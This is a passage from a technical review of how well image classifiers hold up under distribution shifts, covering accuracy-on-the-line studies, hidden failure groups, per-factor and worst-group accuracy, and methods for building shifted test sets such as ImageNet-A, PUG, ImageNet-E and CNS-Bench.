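Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet classifiers are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP. Among models with about 85% accuracy on the easy photographs, OpenAI's large CLIP model was nearly five points behind the ImageNet vision transformer on the hard ones. However, the comparison puts CLIP at a disadvantage because the backgrounds were selected using a CLIP model, and a test built with an ImageNet classifier might favour CLIP. With filtered training data, CLIP was less than two points behind the best ImageNet network.

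Other researchers doubt that background is the main cause of the losses. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) points out that the animals in the hard group are often camouflaged, so even people struggle to find them, while the easy group shows them on white backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) masked out the background before classification. Two of the stronger CLIP models still had gaps of about 10 and 6 points between the groups, so the background can't have been the only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors more to viewpoint, the animal's size and confusion between similar species.

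These objections are convincing about the size of the effect. Since ImageNet classifiers also lose 8 to 20 points, some of the photographs are probably harder. The Waterbirds test, which pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds, gives cleaner evidence that CLIP uses backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. CLIP had not trained on Waterbirds, so it must have learned the association from the web.

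### Multimodal models as classifiers

Classifying images by comparing them with text introduces its own errors. *From What to How* (2025) identified more than 220 failures of CLIP on ImageNet classes. CLIP handled misleading visual cues better than linear classifiers did, but it did significantly worse with class names that have two meanings, such as "crane", and with images that contain text.

Large multimodal models, which take pictures and text and answer in words, can also classify images by choosing from a list of labels. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones that connect CLIP's image network to a language model, giving them 20 easily confused labels for each animal. On CounterAnimal, MiniGPT4's accuracy fell from 48.0% on the easy photographs to 39.7% on the hard ones, and LLaVA's fell from 40.1% to 30.1%. These drops are smaller than those of many CLIP models, but both models already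 misclassified more than half of the easy photographs, which left less room for their accuracy to fall.

Later multimodal models are stronger, but their results on rotated objects were uneven. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on part of LAION-C and described the distortions as a significant challenge for both. All of these models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to those of late 2026.

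Secrecy about training data makes the newer models harder to judge. Calculating Shi and colleagues' revised effective robustness requires a test set that matches each model's training data, and the filtering experiments require the data itself. If a developer publishes neither, outsiders can measure how accurately a model classifies the drawings in ImageNet-R, but they can't tell how much of that accuracy would carry over to a style missing from its training data.

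## Can one average score stand for robustness?

An average score often shows which classifiers will do better on shifted images overall. But it can hide groups of images, sometimes large ones, on which the classifiers with better averages do worse. Scoring subsets of the images separately can reveal these groups, although scores on small subsets are unreliable.

### Accuracy on the line

Taori and colleagues plotted ImageNet classifiers' accuracy on shifted images against their accuracy on the original test set, and found that the points fall close to a line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how far this pattern extends, using more than 3,000 trained models and several kinds of image.

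They rescaled accuracies with the probit function, which has much the same effect as the logarithmic rescaling in the earlier study. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, the probit of an accuracy a is Φ⁻¹(a). An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2. On this scale, the line is

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = m × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + c.

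Suppose the slope m is 1 and the intercept c is −0.5. An original accuracy of 80% converts to 0.84. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.34, which converts back to a shifted accuracy of about 63%. An original accuracy of 90% converts to 1.28, and subtracting 0.5 gives 0.78, which converts back to about 78%. A 10-point increase in original accuracy therefore corresponds to an increase of about 15 points in shifted accuracy.

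The table shows how well a line fitted several shifts. R² is the share of the variation in rescaled shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training images | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A later collection made in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region only | 162 | 0.984 |
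| Rendered household objects | Changed lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Camera-trap pictures, models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap pictures, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding similar training pictures, fell on the same lines as neural networks. Training longer or on more pictures of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it. But a high R² is easier to reach when the models range from very weak to very strong, so it doesn't guarantee that the line will rank the few best models correctly.

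Miller and colleagues say that higher original accuracy reliably brought higher shifted accuracy on many of these tests, but that raising original accuracy may not be the only way to improve shifted accuracy, or the best. This is more cautious than the optimistic reading, which is that developers who want robustness only need to raise original accuracy. Raising original accuracy can also be a slow way to improve shifted accuracy. On the line in the example, a shifted accuracy of 90% requires an original accuracy of about 96%.

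Some shifts did not fit the line. With Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, R² was only 0.44. On Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in tissue images, models with 95% accuracy on the original data scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on images from a new hospital.

A simplified model helps explain when to expect a line. Miller and colleagues considered two classes that form round clouds of points in d dimensions, with spread σ. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their spread by γ, and also moves the centres by an amount β in a random direction. For any linear classifier that does not depend on that direction, with probability at least 1 − δ,

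|Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(original accuracy)| ≤ (β / (γσ)) √(2 ln(2/δ) / d).

The right-hand side shrinks as d grows, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost unrelated to anything the classifier has learned. The result is then nearly a straight line with slope α/γ. But the proof does not cover shifts whose direction depends on what the classifiers learned, such as putting cows on sand when the classifiers have learned to recognise cows by grass.

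### A wider choice of models

The line might also depend on which models researchers include. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that earlier studies compared models that were too alike. They started with ten networks for Camelyon17 that differed only in their random starting point. They retrained each network's last layer ten times, with ten passes through the data each time, and saved a copy after every pass, which gave 1,000 classifiers.

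Among the classifiers built from the same network, those with higher original accuracy usually had lower accuracy at the new hospital. The differences in original accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty that grows when two classifiers respond to the same features of a picture. The original accuracy of these classifiers covered a much wider range. Up to a point, higher original accuracy went with higher accuracy at the new hospital, and beyond that point it went with lower accuracy there.

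The choice of models could make the falling trend disappear. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers from the tenth pass and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical streak, because the classifiers had nearly equal accuracy on the original data but widely different accuracy on the shifted data. An earlier study had reported this pattern for the same dataset.

They found that original and shifted accuracy were inversely related, to differing extents, on four of five further datasets. On Waterbirds, one of the four, the pass with the highest original accuracy often did not have the highest shifted accuracy. In those cases, a developer who keeps only the version with the best original accuracy would discard a more robust one without testing it on shifted data.

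This is good evidence that the two accuracies can conflict, but weaker evidence that they often do, because Camelyon17 was already an exception to the line and Waterbirds was built around a shortcut. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label, can also be enough to make the relationship negative.

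### Which shifts can reveal a shortcut?

On most benchmarks, classifiers with higher accuracy on the original data also have higher accuracy on the shifted data, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If classifiers rely on shortcuts, the reverse should sometimes happen. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute this discrepancy to the benchmarks. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold.

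An earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), explains the idea in words. The link between the shortcut and the label must either reverse in the test or become weak enough compared with the noise. A slight weakening isn't enough, because the shortcut still helps.

A small example puts this in symbols. Let the label y be +1 for cows and −1 for camels. A classifier can measure the animal's shape, which equals ay plus random noise, and the background, which equals by plus independent noise. Both noises have a standard deviation of 1. In the test, b changes to b′ and everything else stays the same. A classifier that uses only the shape has accuracy Φ(a) in both settings. One that adds the two measurements has

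original accuracy = Φ((a + b) / √2) and shifted accuracy = Φ((a + b′) / √2).

The test shows the harm from using the background only if the second classifier does worse than the first, which requires (a + b′) / √2 < a, or b′ < 0.41a. In the table, a = b = 1.

| Background's link to the label in the test (b′) | Shape and background (%) | Shape only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (unchanged) | 92 | 84 |
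| 0.7 (slightly weaker) | 89 | 84 |
| 0.2 (much weaker) | 80 | 84 |
| −1.0 (reversed) | 50 | 84 |

In the second row, the shift lowers the accuracy of the classifier that uses the background, but that classifier still scores highest. A benchmark like this would reward relying on the background as a shortcut.

Salaudeen and colleagues found that most of the widely used benchmarks they checked still show accuracy on the line, so by their argument these do not meet the conditions. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this work, gives a medical example of what such benchmarks could miss. In one collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A classifier that relies on the tube could miss undiagnosed patients, but it will still score well if the test images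 come from hospitals where treated patients also have tubes.

A line suggests that a benchmark is a poor test for shortcuts, but a benchmark without one isn't necessarily a good test. Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 also breaks the line, and Miller and colleagues link this to the statistical structure of the noise. When they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as CIFAR-10 pictures, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. A benchmark that shows a line can still be useful for studying other failures, such as those on chairs seen from below, where the training data lacked similar pictures.

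### Searching for hidden groups

A benchmark can show a linear trend in accuracy overall and still contain images that don't follow it. Suppose a test has 700 ordinary pictures and 300 with misleading backgrounds. A weaker classifier gets 65% of the ordinary pictures and 50% of the misleading ones right, and a stronger one gets 85% and 40%. The average rises from 60.5% to 71.5%, although accuracy on the misleading pictures falls by ten percentage points.

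Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to search for such groups without knowing in advance what the images have in common. It works in four steps:

1. Train many different models on the same training images, up to 4,200 per dataset, and measure each one's original accuracy.
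2. Build a table Z with a row for each model and a column for each shifted test image. Z_ij is 1 if model i labels image j correctly, and 0 otherwise.
3. Choose S images so that the models with higher original accuracy tend to do worse on them.
4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the choice.

For the third step, let s_j be 1 if image j is in the group and 0 if it is not. Model i's accuracy on the group is

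a_i(s) = (1/S) Σ_j Z_ij s_j.

Trying every possible group would take far too long, so the method lets each s_j take any value between 0 and 1 and searches for values that make

corr(Φ⁻¹(original accuracy), Φ⁻¹(a(s))) + λ (S − Σ_j s_j)²

as small as possible. The first term is the correlation across models, and the second keeps the group close to the intended size. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings and the remaining 20% for the final correlations.

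On chest X-rays from a hospital system absent from training, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a selected group of 55,000. The detailed results give a weaker correlation for a group of that size, −0.46, which is also negative. On Terra Incognita, which has pictures from new camera traps, the correlation fell from 0.89 over all 6,122 test images to −0.77 on 1,000 of them.

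The table uses the detailed results to compare the selected groups with random images and with the images the models most often got wrong. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few models with extreme scores have less effect on it. VLCS contains photographs from four older collections, and the PACS test consists of sketches.

| Test | Images in group | Selected group | Selected group, rank correlation | Random images | Most often misclassified |
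|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 50,000 | −0.83 | −0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Terra Incognita | 1,000 | −0.77 | −0.22 | 0.89 | −0.24 |
| Terra Incognita | 1,500 | −0.40 | −0.54 | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| VLCS | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 | 0.94 | −0.23 |
| PACS | 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

PACS provides little evidence of a hidden group, because only small groups reached a negative correlation and the rank correlation for 250 sketches was positive. The strongest result comes from a change of hospital, which is further from the semantic shifts in everyday photographs.

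A search through thousands of images could find a group with almost any property by chance. Using separate test models reduces this risk, because a group that fits accidents in one set of models should not work on another. The X-ray result also held, though with a different strength, when the search and the final test used different families of network. The search does not always find a suitable group, and it failed to on PACS.

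The comparison with random images is less helpful because the method searches for unusual groups, so the groups it selects will necessarily be unusual. A stronger check would be to run the same search on a dataset known to contain no shortcuts. Salaudeen and colleagues also used the same images for the search and the final test, whereas Li's study of hard background pairings tested its result on new photographs and new classifiers.

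The comparison with the most-misclassified images is meant to rule out general difficulty, including wrong labels, as the explanation. Wrong labels could produce a negative correlation by themselves. If a picture of a cat is labeled "dog", an accurate classifier predicts "cat" and is marked wrong, while a weak one may predict "dog" by mistake and be marked right. In many of the smallest most-misclassified groups, the correlation is exactly zero, presumably because every model got every image wrong, leaving no variation to measure. Among chest X-rays, groups of 2,500 to 10,000 of the most-misclassified images had correlations between −0.30 and −0.44, so wrong labels remain a possible explanation for part of the result.

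The selected Terra Incognita images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while many of the rejected images show bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. One category of conditions around the lungs was somewhat more common in the selected X-rays than overall (68% compared with 61%). Salaudeen and colleagues also asked language models to describe the differences, but the descriptions were inconsistent.

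A negative correlation doesn't measure how much accuracy falls, either. The selected X-rays make up 77% of the test set, yet overall accuracy rises with original accuracy. Accuracy on the selected X-rays must therefore fall by less than a third of the gain on the other 23%, and the drop could be much smaller.

The finding may not extend to web-scale models. Salaudeen and colleagues tested models that classify images by comparing them with text, and did not train them on these datasets. The correlations on the selected groups were positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on tissue images. They do not take this as evidence of robustness, because neither the original nor the shifted images match what these models learned from, and some of the images may have been in the training data.

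### Breaking the average into factors

Labels for what differs in each picture make the groups easier to interpret. ImageNet-X provides such labels for the ImageNet validation set, covering sixteen factors such as pose and background. Annotators often ticked several factors for one picture, so Idrissi and colleagues used the annotators' written descriptions to choose one main factor. They then computed

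error ratio = (1 − accuracy on pictures with the factor) / (1 − accuracy on all pictures).

A ratio of 2 means the classifier makes mistakes twice as often on pictures with that factor as on all pictures. It also means the factor is twice as common among the mistakes as among all pictures.

One vision transformer had an average accuracy of 84%. Its error rates for texture, subcategory and objects hidden behind other objects were 2.02 to 2.11 times its average error rate, so it misclassified about a third of the pictures in these groups. The pattern varied by type of object. Snakes were particularly hard to classify when hidden. Unusual poses caused little trouble for dogs, but other objects in the picture and differences between breeds caused more.

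The average was nevertheless quite informative here. Across 209 models, overall accuracy predicted accuracy on each factor well, and most models struggled with the same factors. Training on larger datasets raised accuracy across the factors, while methods designed for robustness brought no significant improvement. But these are all ordinary ImageNet pictures, so the result is weak evidence about more extreme versions of each factor. A low error ratio for pose means that the poses found in ImageNet cause fewer mistakes than average, but the classifier might still fail to recognise a bus on its roof.

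The factors also revealed side effects of training methods. In controlled experiments with a ResNet-50, random colour changes reduced the share of mistakes linked to colour and brightness but increased the share linked to pose. Blurring the training pictures helped with texture but also made pose a bigger problem. Cropping helped with pose and partial views but made subcategory a bigger problem. A developer who looked only at average accuracy could miss these trade-offs.

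Some of the groups are too small for precise comparisons. Pose is the main factor in 15,031 validation pictures and background in 14,743, but an object blocking the view is in only 80, and style in 44. With 80 pictures and an error rate of one third, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Some of the apparent weaknesses may also be due to wrong labels, since Idrissi and colleagues found that the original ImageNet labels were least accurate for the same factors on which the best models did worst.

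### The worst group

If g stands for a group and p_g for its share of the test images, then

average accuracy = Σ_g p_g × acc_g and worst-group accuracy = min_g acc_g.

The average depends on how common each group is, but the worst-group score does not. For the ordinary network in Kumar's Waterbirds study, the average would drop from 97.0% to 82.1% if all four groups were equally common. Reporting the accuracy for every group lets readers calculate an average for the mix of groups they expect, as long as accuracy within each group stays the same.

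Worst-group accuracy also corrects a weakness of error ratios. A classifier that scores 60% on every group has error ratios of exactly 1, which Idrissi and colleagues would call perfectly robust. Another classifier might average 95% and score 65% on its worst group, where its error ratio would be 7. The second classifier is more accurate on every group, and worst-group accuracy correctly ranks it higher.

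Someone still has to choose the groups. In tests such as Waterbirds, they are based on the shortcut. As Li and colleagues explain, the majority groups contain the examples where the shortcut gives the right label, and the minority groups contain the rest. If nobody has thought of the shortcut, or if the groups mix pictures where it helps and where it misleads, the worst-group score may not reveal that a model relies on it. The satellite test that Miller and colleagues used scored models on their worst region, and those scores still fell close to a line.

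Using many small groups creates the opposite problem, because the lowest of several noisy scores is usually below the true accuracy for that group. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 84% on each of the five smallest ImageNet-X groups, which contain 41 to 80 pictures each. The lowest of its five measured scores would average about 78% by chance alone.

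## How are test images for new shifts made and checked?

Researchers get test images for a new semantic shift mainly by collecting photographs, rendering 3D models, editing existing photographs, or generating pictures from text. Collected photographs are the most realistic, but they usually differ from the original images in several ways at once. Rendering gives the most control, but the pictures look more artificial. Editing and generating fall between the two in realism and control. Both can produce a picture that no longer shows the labelled object, so the results depend on how carefully someone checks the pictures.

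| Method | Realism | Control over what changes | Main cost | Risk of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting photographs | High | Low | Months of human review | Low after review |
| Rendering 3D models | Moderate | Very high | 3D models for every class | Very low |
| Editing photographs | Fairly high | Moderate | Outlines or captions, and checks | Moderate |
| Generating from text | Fairly high | Moderate | Computing time and filtering | High for strong shifts |

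### Photographs that fooled a ResNet-50

Classifiers get most photographs right, so collecting them at random is an inefficient way to find failures. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A from photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong. They downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from Flickr, iNaturalist and DuckDuckGo, and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture. They deleted a picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They also limited how often any one confusion between classes could appear, then picked 7,500 clear pictures by hand.

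Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the networks' filter and 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions. The researchers chose 80 of these, or about one in a thousand of the originals. A low score is therefore weak evidence of how common such pictures are, as with the hard viewpoints in ImageNet-V+.

People can still recognize most of the photographs. The researchers estimate that the graduate students who reviewed them would classify about 90% correctly. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the photographs, classified about 2% correctly. Ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on normal photographs of the same classes.

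Choosing test images that one model gets wrong skews comparisons between models. The ResNet-50s used to filter ImageNet-A score close to zero on it by construction. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet also scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while more accurate ones gained at least 8 points on ImageNet-A for every extra point on ImageNet.

A simple model reproduces the bend. Suppose all classifiers find the same pictures easy and the same pictures hard, and each gets everything right up to some level of difficulty. ResNet-50 gets a share r right, and the filter removes those pictures. Weaker classifiers then get none of the remaining pictures right, while a classifier with original accuracy a, higher than r, scores

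(a − r) / (1 − r).

If r is 90%, a classifier with 92% original accuracy scores 20% on the filtered test, and one with 95% scores 50%. Each extra point of original accuracy adds 10 points on the filtered test, which is close to what Taori and colleagues observed.

Real classifiers don't all make the same mistakes. In this example, a network that was as accurate as ResNet-50 but made unrelated mistakes would get about 90% of the filtered pictures right. DenseNet-121's accuracy is only 2%, so the mistakes overlap heavily in practice. Still, any difference in mistakes favors the other network, so ImageNet-A is a poor way to compare it with ResNet-50. CounterAnimal has a similar problem, because its makers used a CLIP model to choose the backgrounds.

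Tests like this can also become outdated quickly. Taori and colleagues give the example of Swag, a language test whose makers filtered it in a similar way. The best model scored 59% when Swag came out, and two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%, about the same as a human expert.

### Rendering one change at a time

ImageNet-A contains many kinds of difficulty without isolating any of them. In *PUG* (2023), Florian Bordes and colleagues at Meta used the Unreal Engine, software for making video games, to control each change exactly. Their PUG: ImageNet test has 88,328 pictures of 724 3D models covering 151 ImageNet classes. It varies one factor at a time: the background, the lighting, the camera angle, or the object's size, texture or rotation.

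A companion set, PUG: Animals, contains 215,040 pictures, covering every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera angles. If a classifier recognises an elephant on a road but not the same elephant in a museum, the background must be the cause. Rendering takes about one second per picture, and 64 graphics processors produced the whole set in about an hour. Getting good 3D models is harder, and the researchers bought them or took them from an online library.

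The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the eleven classifiers tested on PUG: ImageNet.

| Classifier | ImageNet | Size varied | Texture varied | Background varied | Light varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| Vision transformer, larger training set | 84.3 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 26.6 | 4.1 |
| Swin transformer | 83.6 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| Large CLIP | 72.8 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 33.0 | 4.3 |

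Bordes and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on their test. But with only eleven classifiers, a correlation would have to reach about 0.6 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

The low scores are also hard to interpret because the table compares them with accuracy on ImageNet photographs, not on a standard rendering of the same objects. Some of the loss may therefore come from the rendered look. Alcorn and colleagues ruled this out for their rendered buses and traffic lights by first checking that the network did well on ordinary views. For the lighting scores, some of the loss may also come from pictures so dim that people would struggle with them too.

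Dünkel and colleagues point out that snow and other weather are very hard to model with rendering, and that a rendered test needs 3D models for every class it covers.

### Editing a photograph

Researchers can edit a real photograph to try to change one thing. Li, Chen and colleagues (*ImageNet-E*, 2023) took 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals and made eleven versions of each. They used an outline of the animal to separate it from its background. To change its size, position or direction, they removed it, filled the gap, and put back an altered copy. A diffusion model then blended the animal and background together.

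The researchers could also make a background simpler or busier. They measured complexity by treating a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad patches of light and dark to fine detail, and adding up the strengths of these waves. They raised or lowered this total while the diffusion model repainted the background.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three classifiers lost. In the first row, the diffusion model added noise to the picture and removed it again without making any deliberate change.

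| Edit | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 2.0 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| Simpler background | 7.3 | 3.8 | 11.6 |
| Busier background | 13.4 | 4.9 | 15.3 |
| Animal shrunk to 5% of the picture | 21.3 | 9.5 | 25.3 |
| Shrunken animal moved at random | 26.5 | 12.4 | 28.9 |

The first row is a control for damage done by the editing software. This damage is small for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt but accounts for about a third of CLIP's loss on busier backgrounds. The loss in the second row is more surprising, because a simpler background should make an animal easier to see. It may come from removing helpful context or from side effects of the repainting. The last row includes the effect of shrinking the animal, so moving it adds only about 3 to 5 points to the loss.

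ImageNet-E provides another case where better corruption scores did not carry over to a different shift. Training on repainted pictures lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 69.3%. But the network lost 24.2 points of accuracy when the animals were shrunk to 5% of the picture, while the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 21.3.

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) edits photographs through their captions, so it does not need outlines. One model writes a caption, and a language model changes one part of that caption: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the type of picture. An image generator then edits the photograph to match the new caption. In one example, the method replaced the huskies pulling a dog sled with schnauzers, and a ResNet-50 no longer recognised the sled.

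The test covered 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers rely heavily on context. ResNet-50's accuracy was 79.9% on the original images, 79.9% on unedited reconstructions and 74.0% on the edited images. Reconstruction alone had no measurable effect on accuracy, while the edits lowered it by about 6 points.

However, wrong labels could explain much of that loss. Fifteen people rated a sample of 50 edited pictures and judged that the original label was still plausible for 95% of them. If ResNet-50 would otherwise have been as accurate on the remaining 5% as on the originals, wrong labels could account for about 4 of the 5.8 points, though the sample is too small to confirm this. In one of the failures that Prabhu and colleagues describe, the edit turned a typewriter labeled "space bar" into a stapler, which has no space bar.

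### Generating a shift with adjustable severity

A generator can make a whole picture from text, without a starting photograph, as in the earlier *Dataset Interfaces* (2023) and *ImageNet-D* (2024). According to Dünkel and colleagues, *Dataset Interfaces* adds a phrase such as "in the snow" to a description of the object and uses CLIP to remove pictures that no longer match the class. *ImageNet-D* varies backgrounds, textures and materials (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*), and its makers checked the pictures by hand. In both, a shift is either present or absent. Adding a phrase can also change the layout of the whole picture.

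CNS-Bench, from Dünkel and colleagues, makes the shift continuous. It uses Stable Diffusion 2.0, a generator that starts with random noise and removes it in steps. For each combination of class and shift, the researchers trained an adapter, a small set of numbers added to the generator's weights. If θ stands for the original weights and Δ for the adapter, the new weights are

θ + s × Δ,

where s is the severity. At s = 0 the generator is unchanged, and a larger s gives a stronger shift.

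To train the adapter, the researchers compared two texts, such as "fox" (c) and "fox in heavy snow" (c₊). The adapted generator should produce a picture X with a probability proportional to

P(X | c) × P(X | c₊)^η,

where η is a fixed constant. This favours pictures that fit the first text and also look likely under the second. The adapter stays off for the first quarter of the steps, when the generator settles the layout. The same starting noise then gives a series of similar pictures with increasing amounts of snow.

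With such a series, one can ask when a classifier first fails. If f(X(s)) is the classifier's answer at severity s and c is the correct class, the failure point is

s* = min {s : f(X(s)) ≠ c}.

If a classifier is right at 0, 0.5 and 1 but wrong at 1.5, its failure point is 1.5, even if it is right again at 2. Counting the failure points over many series shows whether a classifier fails gradually or suddenly. Failures under snow built up gradually, whereas many failures under cartoon style came at about 1.5.

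CNS-Bench covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. Eight are styles (cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo) and six are weather or air conditions (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm). The researchers generated 420,000 images and kept 192,168, made up of 32,028 without a shift and 32,028 at each of five severities. Training the 1,400 adapters took about 2,000 GPU hours, and generating the images took about 350 more.

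The table gives the average accuracy over all 14 shifts, in per cent, for five of the more than 40 classifiers.

| Classifier | No shift | Severity 1.0 | Severity 1.5 | Severity 2.0 | Severity 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 | 72 |
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet | 87 | 86 | 82 | 77 | 69 |
| ConvNeXt | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 |
| Large CLIP | 87 | 87 | 86 | 85 | 82 |
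| Large DINOv2 | 92 | 92 | 91 | 89 | 86 |

As severity increases, CLIP goes from four points behind ResNet-50 to ten points ahead, so a test at a single severity could put either one first. Rankings also depend on the shift. The vision transformer lost less accuracy than the other architectures under mild painting style and more under strong painting style, while the ranking by accuracy loss under cartoon style was the same at every severity.

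The severity numbers only roughly measure how strong a shift is. People could clearly see the shift in 24% of images at severity 1.0 and in 84% at 2.5. By an automatic measure, raising the severity by 0.5 made the shift stronger in only 73% of cases. Severity 2 may therefore mean heavy snow for one class and light snow for another.

### Removing pictures that no longer show the class

A strong shift can change an image so much that it no longer clearly shows its class. Dünkel and colleagues checked for this on a separate set of snow and cartoon images, after removing series whose unshifted image was already poor. They accepted easy cases automatically, and two people judged each of the others. Almost every image was still a clear example of its class at severity 0.5, but the share fell to 92% at 1.5 and 71% at 2.5. Without a filter, part of a classifier's large apparent drop in accuracy at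 high severities would come from images that no longer match their labels.

The usual filter uses CLIP to measure how well a picture matches the name of its class. Dünkel and colleagues combined four measures. Two compare the picture with a text, and one of those texts mentions the shift. The other two compare it with the unshifted picture, using features from CLIP and DINOv2. Their filter rejects a picture if at least two measures flag it.

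| Filter | Bad pictures removed (%) | Good pictures wrongly removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP and text only | 90 | 36 |
| Four measures combined | 88 | 12 |

The second column matters because the good pictures a filter removes tend to be hard ones. The CLIP filter therefore made ResNet-50 look more robust than it did on the pictures people had approved. The combined filter gave results much closer to those on the approved pictures. In a final check of 300 pictures from the finished test, people found three that did not show the class.

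Even with the combined filter, one wrong rejection removes six pictures, because CNS-Bench keeps a series only if the pictures at all severities pass. The final test leaves out 54% of the generated pictures, and the ones that remain are probably easier than the full set of valid pictures.

### Are generated pictures a fair substitute for photographs?

Generated pictures may differ from photographs in ways unrelated to the intended shift. One answer is to make the comparison pictures the same way, just as an object can be pasted back onto its own background. ImageNet-E and LANCE use reconstructions for this, and each series in CNS-Bench starts with an unshifted generated picture. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, used Gemini to produce both the unusual pictures, such as a three-legged peacock, and the ordinary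 ones, so a difference in accuracy between the two groups can't come simply from one group being generated.

Another approach is to make the generated pictures more like the originals. Dünkel and colleagues trained the generator to represent each class as it appears in ImageNet. This reduced the Fréchet inception distance to ImageNet from 33.8 to 27.1 and raised ResNet-50's accuracy on unshifted pictures from 68% to 74%, though some difference remained.

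Comparing results with those on real photographs is a more direct check, but the comparison with OOD-CV is inconclusive. OOD-CV's weather photographs differ from the training photographs in more than the weather, so ResNet-50's lower accuracy on them (68.4% on 500 photographs) can't show whether the generated weather is too easy. The results for individual types of weather are even less reliable, because CLIP sorted the photographs by type and labelled only 24 as fog.

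There is better evidence that the generated styles resemble real ones. Training a ResNet-50 on a mixture of CNS-Bench and ImageNet images raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by two percentage points. The network must have learned something from the generated drawings and toys that applied to real ones.

### Did the edit change only what it should?

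An image-editing tool used to recolour a car may also alter the road. Yin and colleagues call this "edits leakage". Even small unwanted changes matter in their test because it is for segmentation, which means labelling every pixel. They give the tool an outline of the area it should change, then automatically discard poor images.

Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, check each picture after editing it with newer systems, FLUX.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Image. Software finds the object that should change and traces its outline. It then lines up the two versions of the picture and marks every pixel where the colour or local structure has changed noticeably. If r_in is the share of changed pixels inside the outline and r_out the share outside it, the edit passes when

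r_in > 10% and r_out < 30%.

Each failed edit gets one more attempt. Even with recent editors, this fixes only about 20% of the failures, and the researchers exclude the rest. The limits are fairly loose, since an edit can pass after changing more than a quarter of the surroundings. The check catches edits that redraw the whole scene, but it could miss a small new object that reveals the answer.

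EDCT-Bench and the test by Wang and colleagues are for models that answer questions about pictures, and many of the edits in these tests change the correct answer. They therefore don't test semantic shifts in the sense used here, but the same checks would work for classifiers.

### Biases shared with the models under test

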